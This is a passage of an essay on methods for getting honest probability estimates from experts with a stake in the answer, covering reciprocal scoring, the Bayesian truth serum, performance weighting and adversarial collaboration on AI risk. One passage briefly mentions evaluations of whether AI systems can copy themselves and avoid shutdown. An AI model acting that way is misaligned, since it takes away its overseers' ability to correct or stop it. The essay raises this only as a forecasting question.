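The errors are in standard deviations. The group with prizes for accuracy and the group with prizes for matching did about equally well on their central estimates, but the accuracy group did slightly better when the researchers also counted participants' high and low estimates. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder. However, participants had no obvious stake in the answers, so the experiment did not test whether the method reduces shading.

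A small addition to the theory suggests that the result depends on who is on the other panel. Karger and colleagues assume that a forecaster dislikes being far from the truth and is paid to be close to other people's forecasts. Suppose she also gains from a higher number. Let *p* be her credence, *m* the forecast she expects from the other panel, *α* the strength of her preference for honesty, *π* the size of the prize and *b* the value to her of moving her number from 0 to 1. She then maximizes

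−*α*(*f* − *p*)² − *π*(*f* − *m*)² + *bf*,

so her best forecast is *f* = (*αp* + *πm* + *b*/2)/(*α* + *π*). If the other panel has the same credence and the same stake, it will reason in the same way. Setting *m* equal to *f* gives *f* = *p* + *b*/(2*α*), and the prize disappears from the formula.

The table shows how far she shades when *α* is £100 and *b* is £10.

| The other panel | No prize | Prize of £100 | Prize of £1,000 |
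|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake and is honest | 5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Has the opposite stake | 5 points | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Has the same stake | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

In the last row, each engineer expects the other panel to add five points, so the prize rewards her for adding them too. An official should therefore score experts against people with no stake or an opposing stake. But when opponents are matched, the prize reduces their honest disagreement by the same proportion as it reduces their shading. If two panels with no stake sincerely believe 10% and 20%, a £100 prize would lead them to report about 13% and 17%.

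Karger and colleagues discuss other ways the method might fail. A forecaster may shade toward a bias she expects in the other team, do little work, or cheat with a friend on the other side. She may also ignore something only she knows. They suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%.

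In a second study, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, but agreement did not guarantee accuracy. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the country reported almost 379,000.

Afterwards the researchers asked the forecasters in an anonymous survey whether they had reported what they believed. Of the 19 who completed it, seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their true beliefs by an average of 15%. Their reasons varied, so they may not all have been shading. They had no obvious stake in the policies, so the scoring itself may have given them reasons to misreport.

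*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. In the persuasion tournament, the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates evidently still differed despite prizes for reciprocal scoring, but that does not show whether anyone shaded their estimates.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) also describes a way to pay people without checking the facts, but it does not reward them for agreeing with others. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. A person scores well if her answer is more common than the group predicted.

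Suppose the official asks whether the chance of failure is at least 10%. An engineer who believes it is will probably expect more of her colleagues to say yes than a sceptic would, because she treats her own opinion as evidence about theirs. She might predict that 50% will say yes, and expect the sceptics to predict 30%. If half the panel are sceptics, she expects the typical prediction to be about 39%, so "yes" should be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the panel predicted.

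The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to the geometric mean of its predicted frequencies. In this example, an expert whose honest answer is yes expects to score about 0.26 for saying yes and −0.17 for saying no. A sceptic would expect to score higher by saying no. Each expects to do best by answering honestly, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the truth serum on people they were also paying to exaggerate. They showed 133 people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. Some participants earned an extra 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. These participants claimed to recognise 42% of the invented items without the truth serum and 14% with it. In a second experiment, the bonus was 25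 cents and the figures were 55% and 16%.

Weaver and Prelec's setup is closer to the engineer's situation than Karger and colleagues' experiment, because its participants gained by giving one particular answer. But Weaver and Prelec set the payments so that honesty paid more. In their first experiment, the chance of winning a prize for honesty was worth about $8.33, while claiming to recognise everything would have earned only about $4.17 more in bonuses. An expert with a large stake in a decision would need a much larger prize.

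Prelec's formula can also reward false answers. People who received the bonus but not the truth serum exaggerated so much more than they expected others to that false claims would have scored better than honest denials under the formula. It could likewise reward experts on a panel for shading their estimates if most of them did so and underestimated how many others did.

The truth serum also does not correct sincere mistakes. Even people who were paid for honesty often said they recognised *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, a film that does not exist, probably because they were thinking of the first two *Sister Act* films. Similarly, an engineer with a motivated belief would answer honestly and still be wrong.

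To use the method for probabilities, an official would have to divide the scale into ranges and ask each expert to choose one. Weaver and Prelec's scores were fairly stable with as few as ten respondents, but their participants had only two answers to choose from. With 25 experts and ten ranges, one person's choice could make a range seem surprisingly common.

### Weighting experts by their performance

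The official could give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. In the best-known version, developed by Roger Cooke, experts answer questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows but they do not. For each question, an expert gives a central estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about two answers. Cooke's method gives the most weight to well-calibrated experts with narrow ranges, and can give none to poorly calibrated ones.

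Weighting experts by their test results gives them a reason to answer the test questions honestly, but not the question that matters to the decision. An engineer who wants the reservoir drained can estimate the strength of concrete accurately and then exaggerate the chance of failure. Her good test results may even give her exaggeration more influence. If nine honest engineers say 10% and she says 50%, their simple average is 14%. If her test results earn her half the total weight, the combined estimate is 30%.

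Performance weights are more useful against bad judgement, including motivated beliefs that also affect the test answers. They would probably change little on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and estimates of long-run risks. Superforecasters and domain experts were also about equally accurate overall, so neither group's record justifies ignoring the other.

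### Bringing the two sides together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that ran for eight weeks in spring 2023 with 11 domain experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for short-run questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

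| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

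The two sides could explain each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not cause the gap. The gap narrowed slightly, but not necessarily because of the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Such limited movement is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars on whether a collaboration had changed their beliefs or their opponent's. About 34% said it had, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

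The sceptics' answers are some evidence against their having understated the risk to appear sober. They put the chance of severe harm within 1,000 years at 30%, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. People worried about sounding alarmist would hardly have given such a high number. We can learn little about experts in general from the size of the gap between the two groups, because the organisers recruited people who disagreed, and found the concerned ones partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

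Adversarial collaboration can make shading harder to hide, though it does not remove anyone's reason to shade. One of the most promising questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 points, but questions like this also make it possible to check whether forecasters are consistent.

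Rosenberg and colleagues show how informative such a question can be by describing a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She gives some event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it does not, she will raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. If she had exaggerated her overall estimate to 40% but answered the other questions honestly, those answers would still imply 25%. A careful person could hide the exaggeration by adjusting all four numbers. An honest person might also contradict herself by mistake, so an inconsistency is a reason to ask more questions rather than proof of shading.

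### Asking about probabilities and values separately

One of the sceptics thought "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. People who think this way can support strict rules without a high p(doom), but they can't say so in a survey that collects only probabilities. An expert who wants strict rules may then raise her estimate to show that support.

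The engineer with a credence of 30% has this problem because she values the loss from a failure at £25 million, while the official values it at £10 million. If he asks only for a probability, she says 50% to reach his threshold. If he also asks how bad a failure would be and what she would do, she can report 30%, explain the damage to the river and recommend draining.

This changes her reason to shade only if he takes her other answers into account. Suppose he adopts a figure halfway between their valuations, £17.5 million. Draining still costs £5 million, so his threshold falls to about 29%. An engineer with a credence of 30% then no longer needs to exaggerate it, though one with a credence of 25% still does. She might also exaggerate the damage to the river, but the official can question that figure or ask someone else, whereas he cannot look up her credence.

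The official can also ask how each decision would change the probability of failure, but he has to word the question carefully. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still expect more deaths if a government requires them, because governments are more likely to do so during severe outbreaks. Similarly, an engineer might assume that if the official drains the reservoir next year, it will be because he has found new cracks. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and nothing else changes.

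Some disagreements about AI may be easier to see if experts answer several narrower questions. *Why They Disagree* sorts the arguments in podcast debates about AI risk into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. An expert who rejects only a moral premise need not dispute the probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur, and how strong it is that the risk will not. An expert who sees little evidence either way could then say so instead of choosing a number in the middle. But her answers would still be hard to check, and she could exaggerate the evidence for the side she favours.
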